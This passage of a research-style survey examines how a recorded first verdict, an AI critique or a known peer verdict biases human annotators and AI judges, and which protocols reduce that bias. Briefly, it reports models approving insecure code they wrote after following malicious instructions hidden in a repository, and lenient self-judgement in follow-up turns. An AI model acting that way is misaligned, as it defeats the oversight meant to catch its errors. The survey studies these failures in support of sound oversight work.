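In real peer review, authors use rebuttals to tell reviewers that they were wrong. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared scores before and after the rebuttal in more than 74,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Nearly all the changes were increases.

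Much of this stability may have causes other than commitment. When the score stayed the same, the reviewer had joined the discussion in only 31% of cases in 2024 and 39% in 2025, compared with over 80% when the score rose. ICLR also used a coarse scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer who had given a 6 and now thought slightly better of the paper had to either keep the score or raise it to 8. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) examines reviews where half-point changes were possible. In those reviews, 29.7% of overall scores changed, most by exactly half a point.

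The first score and the other reviewers' scores were the best predictors of a change. Reviewers whose first score was low, or lower than their colleagues' scores, were more likely to raise it. This could mean that they listened to the authors or that they conformed to the other reviewers, whose scores they could see. Disagreement between reviewers shrank by 9% to 10%, and many scores changed within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have replied. The increases could also reflect regression to the mean, since an unusually low score is often partly a mistake that a second look tends to correct.

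Even a perfect record of every change would not answer the main question, whether reviewers changed their scores as much as the rebuttals deserved, because no reviewer at ICLR read the paper and the rebuttal together before giving a first score. An average rise of half a point could be exactly what the rebuttals deserved, or only half of it. Kargaran and colleagues describe their findings as correlational for this kind of reason.

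Experiments on whether reviewers influence one another give mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores attributed to fictitious reviewers. They also cite a randomised trial at another conference that found no sign of herding in reviewers' discussions.

Revision can also leave a verdict with reasons written for an earlier one. Some peer-review datasets keep only the revised score and pair it with the review written before the rebuttal. *From peer review nuances to best practices* reports that this mismatch changed which AI model seemed best at predicting scores from the text. A developer who trains a model on revised verdicts and the original explanations would make the same mistake, teaching the model to connect reasons with verdicts they were not written to support.

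### Twenty minutes of research on an AI's answer

An evaluator who doubts a critique can look for evidence herself. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to do this for 48 questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct. They then read an answer and argument by GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and estimated the probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and estimated the probabilities once more.

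The research helped on the whole. Among participants who had only GPT-4's answer to guide them, it roughly doubled the odds they gave the correct answer. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer, even in the second wave of the study, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus.

Useful research should on average weaken belief in a false answer. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of GPT-4's answer, and a search supports that answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A supportive search takes her to 86%, and an unsupportive one takes her down to 50%. In the cases where GPT-4 is wrong, she should therefore end up at:

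0.4 × 86% + 0.6 × 50% ≈ 64%

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias. They suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including claims that did not settle the question. In one Lojban question, for example, the two possible translations differed in a single word, so confirming that the rest of the sentence was correct could not help a participant choose between them.

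Another possibility is that websites also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Checking this requires results from people who researched the same questions without first reading an AI's answer. Ten people did so and averaged 73% correct, about the same as everyone else. But their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and ten people are too few to show how the AI's errors affected the other participants.

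If the participants were defending a verdict, it was mostly GPT-4's, because their own first probabilities were close to even and they moved towards GPT-4 as soon as they read its argument. As in the team's first study, everyone recorded a probability beforehand, so the effect of doing so remains unknown. It may matter little whether an overseer's belief came from herself or from the AI, because either way she reads the new evidence with an answer already in mind.

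Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list did not help. Participants with the list got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but those with the list moved less towards it when it was right. In the first wave, the list made people slightly but significantly less accurate (72% against 74%), although this difference disappeared in the second.

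The quality of the lists probably explains part of this. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert's research in a productive direction. For the Lojban sentence, GPT-4 recommended checking two phrases that appeared in both translations.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI can also point out flaws directly. In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, people with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. People with critiques also rated the model's own summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without critiques.

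These evaluators had no earlier verdict to revise, because Saunders and colleagues made sure that none of them had seen the text before and showed them the critiques from the start. The researchers had first tried to help people choose between two answers, which is closer to preference annotation. Critiques written by people improved those choices, but the benefit of the model's critiques was so small that it could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment.

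Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in code. In the main experiments in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the critique again came before the contractors' own judgement. Contractors wrote their reviews in a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and included fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's.

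McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing revision when they ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique did so in 6%. The difference exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because CriticGPT had already picked out the answers most likely to be faulty. The second contractor was also checking someone else's verdict rather than revising their own, and the people who read the critiques apparently were too.

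Contractors in the same project did favour their own work. After planting a bug and describing it, they rated their description alongside critiques by AI models, and typically rated it higher than independent raters did. For the evaluation, the researchers therefore made sure that nobody rated a critique they had written.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which an AI commented on more than 20,000 reviews about an hour after the reviewers had submitted their verdicts. The reviewers could revise their text or ignore the comments. But the AI criticised the reviews, for example for being vague, and not the papers. The control group received no feedback, so the study can show whether feedback led to better reviews, but not whether it would have worked better before the reviewer had settled on a score.

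### When the critique supplies the verdict

An evaluator who reads the AI's opinion before forming her own may simply adopt it. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked single sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy, with help from an AI fact-checker. Different groups saw different amounts of the fact-checker's work, and nobody had to rate a sentence before seeing the help.

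On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time without help. The only form of help that significantly raised accuracy, to 73.3%, was showing people search results and quotations from websites without the AI's reasoning or conclusion. People shown only this evidence did better than unaided people when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

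Even the quotations stopped helping once the raters had more practice. By the third round of experiments, unaided raters had become much more accurate, and they did better than those who saw the AI's full argument, verdict and confidence. A developer who tests a critique format on new annotators could therefore choose one that makes experienced annotators less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar problem on a larger scale, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one format, people saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in most of them. Both kinds of help came before the person's verdict.

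Taking the majority view of three people, overall accuracy hardly changed with Sonnet's help, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions, so the two effects nearly cancelled out:

0.65 × 7.3 − 0.35 × 16.1 ≈ −0.9 points

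Gemini's help had the same pattern, and accuracy on its errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overseers add most when they catch what the AI misses, and they did this far less often with help. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not assign the help at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The AI assistants also had no search engine for the factual questions, which made their advice worse than it could have been.

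When evaluators read the same critique, their agreement can also look more independent than it is. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to prove much, but the 2026 paper itself raises the concern that a critique can anchor its readers.

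An evaluator who sees the critique first therefore has no verdict of her own to defend, but she also has none to compare with the AI's, which could lead her to defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to make a decision before seeing it. For an evaluator who tends to defer, a first verdict may be useful because she is a little reluctant to give it up.

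## Protocols that hide the earlier verdict or pass it to another judge

A first verdict can protect an evaluator from simply adopting an AI's opinion, but it feeds the commitment loop if she later counts it as evidence. A developer can keep the protection and still break the loop by recording the verdict and then hiding it, or its author, from whoever judges next. There are several ways to do this:

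| Protocol | What the judge sees | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The item, in a new session | The AI judge's earlier turns |
| Blind repetition | The item, weeks or months later | The person's own verdict, and the fact that she has judged the item before |
| Blind second judge | The item | The other judge's verdict |
| Re-attribution | The item and the earlier verdict | Who really gave the verdict |
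| Anonymous discussion | Every model's answer, in random order | Which model gave which answer |

### Why a copied verdict adds so little

Suppose two judges score the same answer. Each score has an error with variance v, and the two errors have correlation r. The average of the scores then has the error variance:

(v + v + 2rv) / 4 = v(1 + r) / 2

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the second score halves the variance. With r = 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.75v. If the second judge mostly copies the first, r might be 0.9 and the variance is still 0.95v, so the developer gains little by paying for a second verdict. Adding more judges who copy hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below r × v.

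Two judges prone to the same mistakes make correlated errors even if neither copies the other, so hiding the earlier verdict removes only the correlation that comes from seeing it.

### Re-judging in a fresh context

A developer can remove an earlier verdict from an AI judge's context by opening a new session. Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged its own code patches best in a fresh context. They also tested models that had written insecure code after following malicious instructions hidden in a repository. These models were five times more likely to approve such code when it appeared in their own turn than in a fresh context. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when asked in a follow-up question. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

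A fresh context takes more computing because the system has to process the transcript again. When a model answers a follow-up question in the same conversation, the system can reuse its earlier calculations.

The bigger limitation is that a new session uses the same model. A judge that picked the wrong pasta answer because it was longer will probably pick it again for the same reason, so its agreement with itself would be weak evidence that the answer is right. Using a different model should lower the correlation between the two verdicts, if that model doesn't share the preference for length. The developer also has to remove the old verdict from the item. GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many mislabelled messages when they came with the old label, even though it had not given that label.

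### Asking the same person months later

A person cannot open a fresh context, so the developer has to wait until she has forgotten her verdict. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 professional examiners after about seven months. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints they had judged before, but nobody told them the pairs were repeats. For each pair, they either decided whether the prints came from the same finger or different fingers, or left the question open. The researchers knew where every print came from, so they could identify the errors.

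Fingerprint examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that two prints did not match. But they repeated only 30% of their false exclusions, where they had decided that prints from the same finger came from different fingers. They repeated none of their four false matches, though four cases are too few to show much.

Blind repetition therefore exposes many errors, but it also leads examiners to change decisions that were not errors. In 1,000 comparisons of prints from the same finger, these examiners would make about 88 false exclusions and change about 62 of them when they repeated the comparisons. They would also change roughly one in ten of the other 912 decisions, or about 91. Only about 40% of the changes would involve a false exclusion, and someone would still have to find out which ones.

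Preference annotators would probably produce even more false alarms. In the small study where participants chose between the same AI responses again after three days, they changed 32% of their choices. Three days may also be too short for annotators to forget a memorable answer, and a long delay is impractical if the developer needs the labels soon.

### A second judge who does not know the first verdict

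A second judge can start immediately. Ulery and colleagues found that when another examiner judged the same prints without knowing the first decision, the second examiner repeated a false exclusion in only 19% of cases. If examiners' errors were unrelated, the figure would have been about 8.8%, the group's overall rate of false exclusions, so some prints evidently mislead many examiners.

These figures give a rough idea of r in the averaging formula. If both verdicts are wrong with probability p, and the later one is wrong with probability q when the earlier one was wrong, then:

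r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

A judge who always copies has q = 1, so r is 1. With p = 8.8%, the formula gives:

| Who judges again | q | r | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another examiner, blind | 19% | 0.11 | 0.56v |
| The same examiner, seven months later | 30% | 0.23 | 0.62v |
| Anyone who copies the first decision | 100% | 1 | v |

These estimates are crude because the percentages come from different samples of prints, but they suggest that changing the examiner helps less than preventing the second judge, whoever it is, from copying the earlier verdict.

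Crime laboratories often let the second examiner see the first one's conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* compared this practice with blind review in real casework. Examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of cases when the second examiner was blind, but in only 12.5% when the second examiner knew the first conclusion. If the two sets of cases were similar, knowing the first conclusion suppressed about 70% of disagreements.

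The correct answers in real cases are unknown, so the study cannot show that blind examiners were right more often. It also found that the odds of a conclusion becoming the final one were about 2.5 times as high when it came from the higher-status examiner. A laboratory that hides the first verdict from the second examiner can therefore still lose the benefit when the two meet to settle their disagreement.

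In 2024, three examiners in Rhode Island matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun, because the marks on them came from different types of firearm. Their agreement looked like strong confirmation, but their verdicts were not independent. Scientific American reports that the examiners focused on the few marks that lined up and overlooked obvious differences, and that non-blind verification made the problem worse.

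Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification because it reinforces errors while appearing to corroborate them. They are more cautious about its replacement, blind verification. They know of only one empirical study of verification in firearms work and call for research into how well the blind form catches errors.

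### Revealing information in a fixed order

Forensic scientists also try to stop one piece of information from biasing how they interpret another. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Official investigators found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. Examiners had used Mayfield's clear print to decide what they could see in the blurred one, then treated the resemblance as evidence. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear procedure partly because of this finding.

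*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and co-authors, 2015) describes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. She must also state her confidence in her conclusions, and the procedure limits how far she may change her original analysis after the comparison.

In AI oversight, an annotator could record which claims in an answer she believes before she reads a critique or a colleague's verdict, so that neither shapes her first reading. Unlike the other protocols here, sequential unmasking deliberately commits examiners to their first analysis by limiting later changes. The limit protects a sound analysis from suggestive information, but it also makes a mistaken one harder to correct. Recording the examiner's confidence helps, because a reviewer can then allow larger changes to an analysis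 the examiner was unsure of.

Dror and colleagues proposed this procedure in a letter to a journal but did not test it. The measured effects above come from blind repetition and blind verification, so they don't show how many errors sequential unmasking would prevent.

### Showing people their own arguments as someone else's

An overseer might judge her earlier reasons more critically if she did not know they were hers. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* with a variation on choice blindness. They asked 237 people to solve five short logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and to explain their choices. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different one, and could change their minds. The researchers had prepared these arguments but presented them as coming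 from other participants.

On the fourth problem, the researchers credited each participant with an answer she had not given, and presented her real answer and written argument as another person's. They credited participants who had been wrong with the right answer, and those who had been right with the most common wrong answer.

When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the 108 remaining participants whose choices the researchers could classify, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer falsely presented as theirs. These 108 participants rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, and their share of right answers rose from 41% to 62%.

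To check whether people simply do better when they see a problem again, the researchers asked another 174 people for a quick, intuitive answer first. The participants then saw the problem again, wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. Only about one in seven changed their answer, and participants abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% against 17%). When the researchers later presented the same arguments as someone else's, participants who didn't recognise them as their own rejected 58% of them (69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones).

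People therefore seem to be poor critics of an argument while they are writing it in support of their own answer, and better ones when it appears to come from somebody who disagrees with them. But several features of the design make the result less useful for oversight than it first appears:

- The researchers changed two things at once, because they attributed the argument to someone else and also gave the participant a different answer to defend. Trouche and colleagues note that people examine arguments less carefully when they agree with the conclusion, whoever wrote them. An annotator who still prefers the wrong pasta answer might therefore accept her old argument for it even under another name.
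- One of the two answers on the page was always right, so a participant who tossed a coin would have been right half the time. This may explain part of the rise to 62%. It does not explain why people rejected more of their bad arguments than their good ones.
- The results leave out everyone who reported noticing the trick, and those people had solved the problem correctly more often. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, raises the possibility that the others were just not paying much attention.

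Re-attribution also requires the developer to deceive annotators, who may stop trusting the platform once they find out. An honest alternative is to have annotators review one another's verdicts and reasons. Someone other than the writer then reads each argument, but that reader knows the earlier verdict, which is also the weakness of non-blind verification.

A single sentence in the prompt can tell an AI judge that its earlier verdict came from another model, but the effect is uncertain. Kumaran and colleagues eliminated Gemma's tendency to stick to its answer by attributing the answer to another model, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that such statements hardly changed ratings of code in a user's message. Moving the verdict out of the judge's own turn seems safer than relying on a statement about who wrote it.

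### Removing names from discussions among AI models

In multi-agent debate, several AI models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Despite the name, the models do not argue for assigned sides before a judge. The standard prompt tells each model which answer was its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this prompt with an anonymous version that labelled the answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put them in random order.

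They looked at cases where a model and its peer had disagreed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the model switched to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it kept its own. The researchers split the gap between them into two parts:

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T

Here b is the model's existing belief in each answer, w is the weight it gives an answer because of who gave it, and T is its total belief across all answers after the update. Without names, the model cannot give different weights to itself and its peer. If both are copies of the same model, the differences in belief also cancel out on average, so the gap should be about zero.

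With names shown, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without names, the figures were 51% and 49%. The researchers tested five models, most of them small and from 2024 or earlier, on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, names made the model favour its peer more, and in the other two they made it favour itself.

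Excessive deference was thus more common than stubbornness. Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it could see was found in a different task. Gemma was shown single-letter answers, while these models were given a peer's full argument and told to provide an updated response. The order of the answers may also explain part of the effect, since the standard prompt put the model's own answer before its peer's, while the anonymous one shuffled them.

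Removing names helped models keep right answers. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B became 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for its peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to make the opposite switch. Yet overall accuracy hardly changed in the experiments. One reason may be that models agree on most questions, so there are few disagreements that removing names could affect. Another is that when two models defer to each other, they swap answers, which leaves the number of right answers the same.

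Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that anonymity should not be expected to raise accuracy. However, their mathematical model counts participants' answers and does not include the quality of their arguments, so it leaves out the main way a discussion could help.

Names can carry useful information, since a model should give more weight to a peer that knows more. The researchers tested this by telling some models to act as a doctor and others as a general assistant. Anonymity reduced conformity to both by about a third, from 52% to 35% for the doctor and from 64% to 43% for the assistant. But the "doctor" was no more accurate than the assistant, so hiding the names removed little useful information. Anonymity could do more harm in a discussion between a specialist model and a much weaker one.

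### Lost evidence, extra work and overreaction

Hiding a verdict can also hide what the judge learned while reaching it. An annotator who ran a piece of code and saw it crash has better evidence than a new judge who only reads the code. The developer can keep that evidence by passing on the error message without the score. In the fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, people likewise benefited most from search results and quotations without the AI's conclusion. But if the file contains only evidence against answer A, the next judge can guess that the previous judge rejected it.

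A second human verdict also doubles labour costs. With money for 1,000 verdicts, a developer can label 1,000 pairs once or 500 pairs twice. Labelling more pairs once may be better for training a reward model, because random errors partly average out across many examples. Checking twice makes more sense when a single mistake could lead to the approval of a dangerous output.

Developers can save money by repeating only the doubtful verdicts. Ulery and colleagues found that examiners agreed less with themselves and with one another on comparisons they had rated as difficult. Developers could similarly use an annotator's rating of how strongly she prefers an answer to choose which verdicts to repeat, but this would miss errors she was confident about. They could estimate how common those errors are by also repeating a random sample of her other verdicts.

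With AI judges, overreaction is a greater concern than labour. Hiding the first verdict from a judge that resists changing it can make the judge change it too easily, as happened with Gemma.

People are less exposed to this risk because they usually remember some of what they decided, even if the form no longer shows it. That memory also means that hiding the record does less to reduce the influence of their earlier verdict. Hiding it may not always be necessary either, since the reviewers who saw the repaired chart corrected their evaluation scores while they could still see their first reviews.

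When a critic offers only an opinion, the developer can keep the AI judge from overreacting by hiding the opinion from it. If the judge and the critic make independent errors, the developer can use Bayes' rule to combine the judge's confidence with the critic's accuracy. The judge needs to read the critique only if it contains an argument or evidence to check.

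## Protocols that change how the first verdict is given and checked

Hiding a verdict from the next judge does not improve the verdict itself. Developers can also change what an overseer does before she commits to a verdict, and check afterwards that the recorded verdict is the one she gave.

### Criteria before answers

An annotator who settles her criteria before she sees the answers can't choose them afterwards to justify her pick. Otherwise, she could pick the longer of two answers about pasta and then decide that detail matters most, or pick the shorter one and decide that brevity does.

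In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), participants assessing applicants for police chief rated education as more important when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it, but their ratings did not shift this way for a female applicant. The preference for men disappeared when participants rated the importance of each qualification before learning the applicant's sex.

Wu recommends that preference annotators also state their criteria before they commit to a choice, but did not test this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that stating criteria first helps AI judges. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions, judging every pair in both orders. In a further test, the judge first wrote a scoring guide for each question and applied it to every pair. The share of pairs on which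 the verdict depended on the order fell by 16.1%, which would take a judge from 40% to about 34%. The judge's verdicts also came 11.0% closer to forming a single consistent ranking.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. If the pasta annotator decides in advance to reward clarity, friendliness and detail, she will pick the wrong answer every time, so the choice of criteria matters as much as the timing. Arunkumar had an AI judge rate the overall quality of explanations of rejected applications. The ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when the judge first had to say whether following the explanation would get the application accepted, and 0.89 when it was not asked that question.

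### Reasons before the verdict

The judges that Feng and colleagues tested normally explained themselves before giving a verdict. The researchers also had them answer immediately, without an explanation. On easy pairs, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent. On hard pairs, where a single model had written all six answers, seven became less consistent and six became more so. These are some of the results for hard pairs:

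| Judge | Verdict depended on order, with explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 44% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 35% |

Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need to write an explanation but the best ones don't. However, GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on these pairs, and it improved when it stopped writing explanations.

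Annotators and AI judges who must give reasons before a verdict may still favour one answer before they start writing. An annotator may prefer answer B at a glance and then write a paragraph to support it. An AI judge has processed both answers before it writes its first word, so its activations may already favour one of them. Each sentence it writes in favour of that answer then makes the same verdict more likely. This would fit the finding by Turpin and colleagues that models' explanations can omit biases that influenced their answers.

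An experimenter can test for an unstated verdict by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after ten, the last nine sentences probably did not produce it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), early cuts rarely changed the answer on some tasks but often changed it on others.

Tapwal and colleagues tested a stricter order with their five small judges. The judge first wrote notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, with a quotation to support each note. It could not edit the notes afterwards, and had to base its scores on them alone. The researchers compared this format with a plain verdict and with a prompt that merely listed the four criteria:

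| Format | Ties, without labels | Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared | Verdicts moved by padding one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short reason | About 0% | 76–85% | 4–11% |
| Criteria listed in the prompt | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14% |
| Quoted evidence locked first | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2% |

Listing the criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because a longer summary looks more complete. The published prompt for this format has the judges give the verdict before the explanation, which may also matter.

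Locking the evidence worked much better, but part of its stability comes from the format itself, because a judge that has to score from fixed notes can barely respond to anything it learns later. That is useful when the new information is an irrelevant label and harmful when it is a sound critique. A developer who uses this format for critique-based oversight should let the judge add new evidence to its notes while keeping the original notes visible. Locking also requires extra prompts and produces many ties, which were correct here because the summaries were equivalent.

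### A probability instead of a bare choice

If an annotator is 75% sure of answer B and a critique lowers her confidence to 55%, she still picks B, so recording her probability captures a change that recording only her choice would miss. A probability may also be easier to revise, since going from 55% to 45% is a small correction, while switching from B to A means admitting a mistake. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers who record probabilities revise more freely.

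Developers can train a reward model on probabilities directly. If an annotator gives answer A a probability of q, and d is A's lead in score, training minimises:

−q × ln σ(d) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − σ(d))

This is smallest when σ(d) = q. A probability of 60% therefore pulls the lead towards ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. A click for A with no stated probability counts as q = 1 and keeps pushing the lead up until other labels pull it back.

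Asking for the probability that A is better than B can produce a different verdict from asking for a separate score for each. Feng and colleagues found that even the most consistent judge, GPT-5-Chat, preferred the answer it had scored higher in only 78% of easy pairs, and in no more than 42% of hard ones. Tied scores may account for some of the mismatch. The probabilities people give are also noisy and often overconfident, so a developer should check them against known answers before relying on them.

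### Waiting for both sides

A debate judge who waits until the debate is over to give a verdict has no recorded position to defend. Waiting has no drawback when the judge is reading a finished transcript. In a live debate, she can still ask questions, but she should not reveal which side she favours, and someone else has to decide when the debate ends.

Research on juries offers indirect support. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Hastie, Penrod and Pennington report that mock juries that went through the evidence before voting deliberated longer and more thoroughly than those that began with a vote. But the juries chose their own approach, so the difference may be because more careful jurors preferred to start with the evidence.

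A judge who waits to give her verdict can still privately make up her mind in the meantime. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, hearing both sides made participants more sceptical of the AI but did not clearly make them more accurate.

An annotator in a live conversation cannot simply postpone her verdict, because someone has to choose a reply before she can write the next message. A program could choose the reply at random instead, and she could judge all the pairs at the end without having picked the replies that later ones build on. However, the conversation would continue from the worse reply about half the time, which would make it less like the conversations that developers want to train on.

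### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Students usually judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted, and came away more convinced of their original view. Instructions to be as objective as possible hardly helped. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

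An evaluator reading a critique could ask herself whether she would accept the same objection to an answer she disliked. This takes seconds and does not require her to change her verdict. This kind of check can backfire if the developer demands too much. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. The participants seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few alternatives. Asking an evaluator for one or two reasons why she might be wrong is therefore safer than asking for ten.

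AI judges may need a different instruction. Gemma overreacted to opposing advice from another model, and telling a judge to argue against its own verdict might have the same effect. A developer should check how often this prompt makes a judge abandon correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

### Accountability announced in advance

Overseers may think more carefully if they know that they will have to explain their verdict, but only if they know before they see the evidence. Tetlock (1983), in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, as did those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it. People who learned this before reading did not give the early evidence too much weight.

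Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), likewise found that people who know before forming an opinion that they will be held accountable tend to examine the evidence self-critically, while those who find out after committing themselves tend to look for justifications. It also found that accountability helps most when people don't know their audience's view, and when the audience cares about accuracy and how people reach their decisions. People who know the audience's view often move towards it.

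An annotation form that asks for reasons only after the annotator has chosen an answer asks at the worst time. The developer should tell annotators at the start that they will have to give reasons and that reviewers will assess how they weighed the evidence, without hinting at which answers the reviewers prefer. Tracking how often annotators change their minds would undo the benefit. The reviews also take time, but reviewers can examine a random sample.

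### Who goes first, the person or the AI

Deciding before seeing an AI's answer can make people defer to it less, but it can also make them more committed to their own first answer. Fogliato and colleagues found signs of both in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording the first reading did not make them take longer.

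Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a first verdict reduces agreement with the AI by d percentage points, whether or not the advice is right, and the AI is right with probability a. With two possible answers, accuracy changes by:

d × (1 − a) − d × a = d × (1 − 2a)

If d is 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time, recording a first verdict lowers overseers' accuracy by 6 points. It raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time, or if deciding first protects overseers from bad advice more than it deprives them of good advice. But even with this AI, recording a first verdict is worthwhile if following wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

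A newer trial found little difference between the two orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. It was 75% with conventional resources. In a trial of this size, the three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance.

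The trial also exposed a problem with having the person answer first. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a later check of 58 cases compared the AI's output with the clinicians' first three diagnoses. All three matched in 48% of cases when the AI answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. The AI was told to reason independently but could see the clinician's opinion, so a clinician who takes its agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own verdict twice. A developer can prevent this by withholding the person's verdict from the AI until it has recorded its own.

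Some practitioners already favour having the person make a judgement before consulting the AI. An essay in Time about a tool for reading MRI scans recommends that radiologists read each scan carefully before using the tool as a second opinion.

AI judges face a similar choice when an answer comes with an explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on questions about images. When a plausible explanation was added, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". On average, explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers but did not clearly improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

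Signal detection theory separates these two effects. If a judge accepts a share H of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

- discriminability = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

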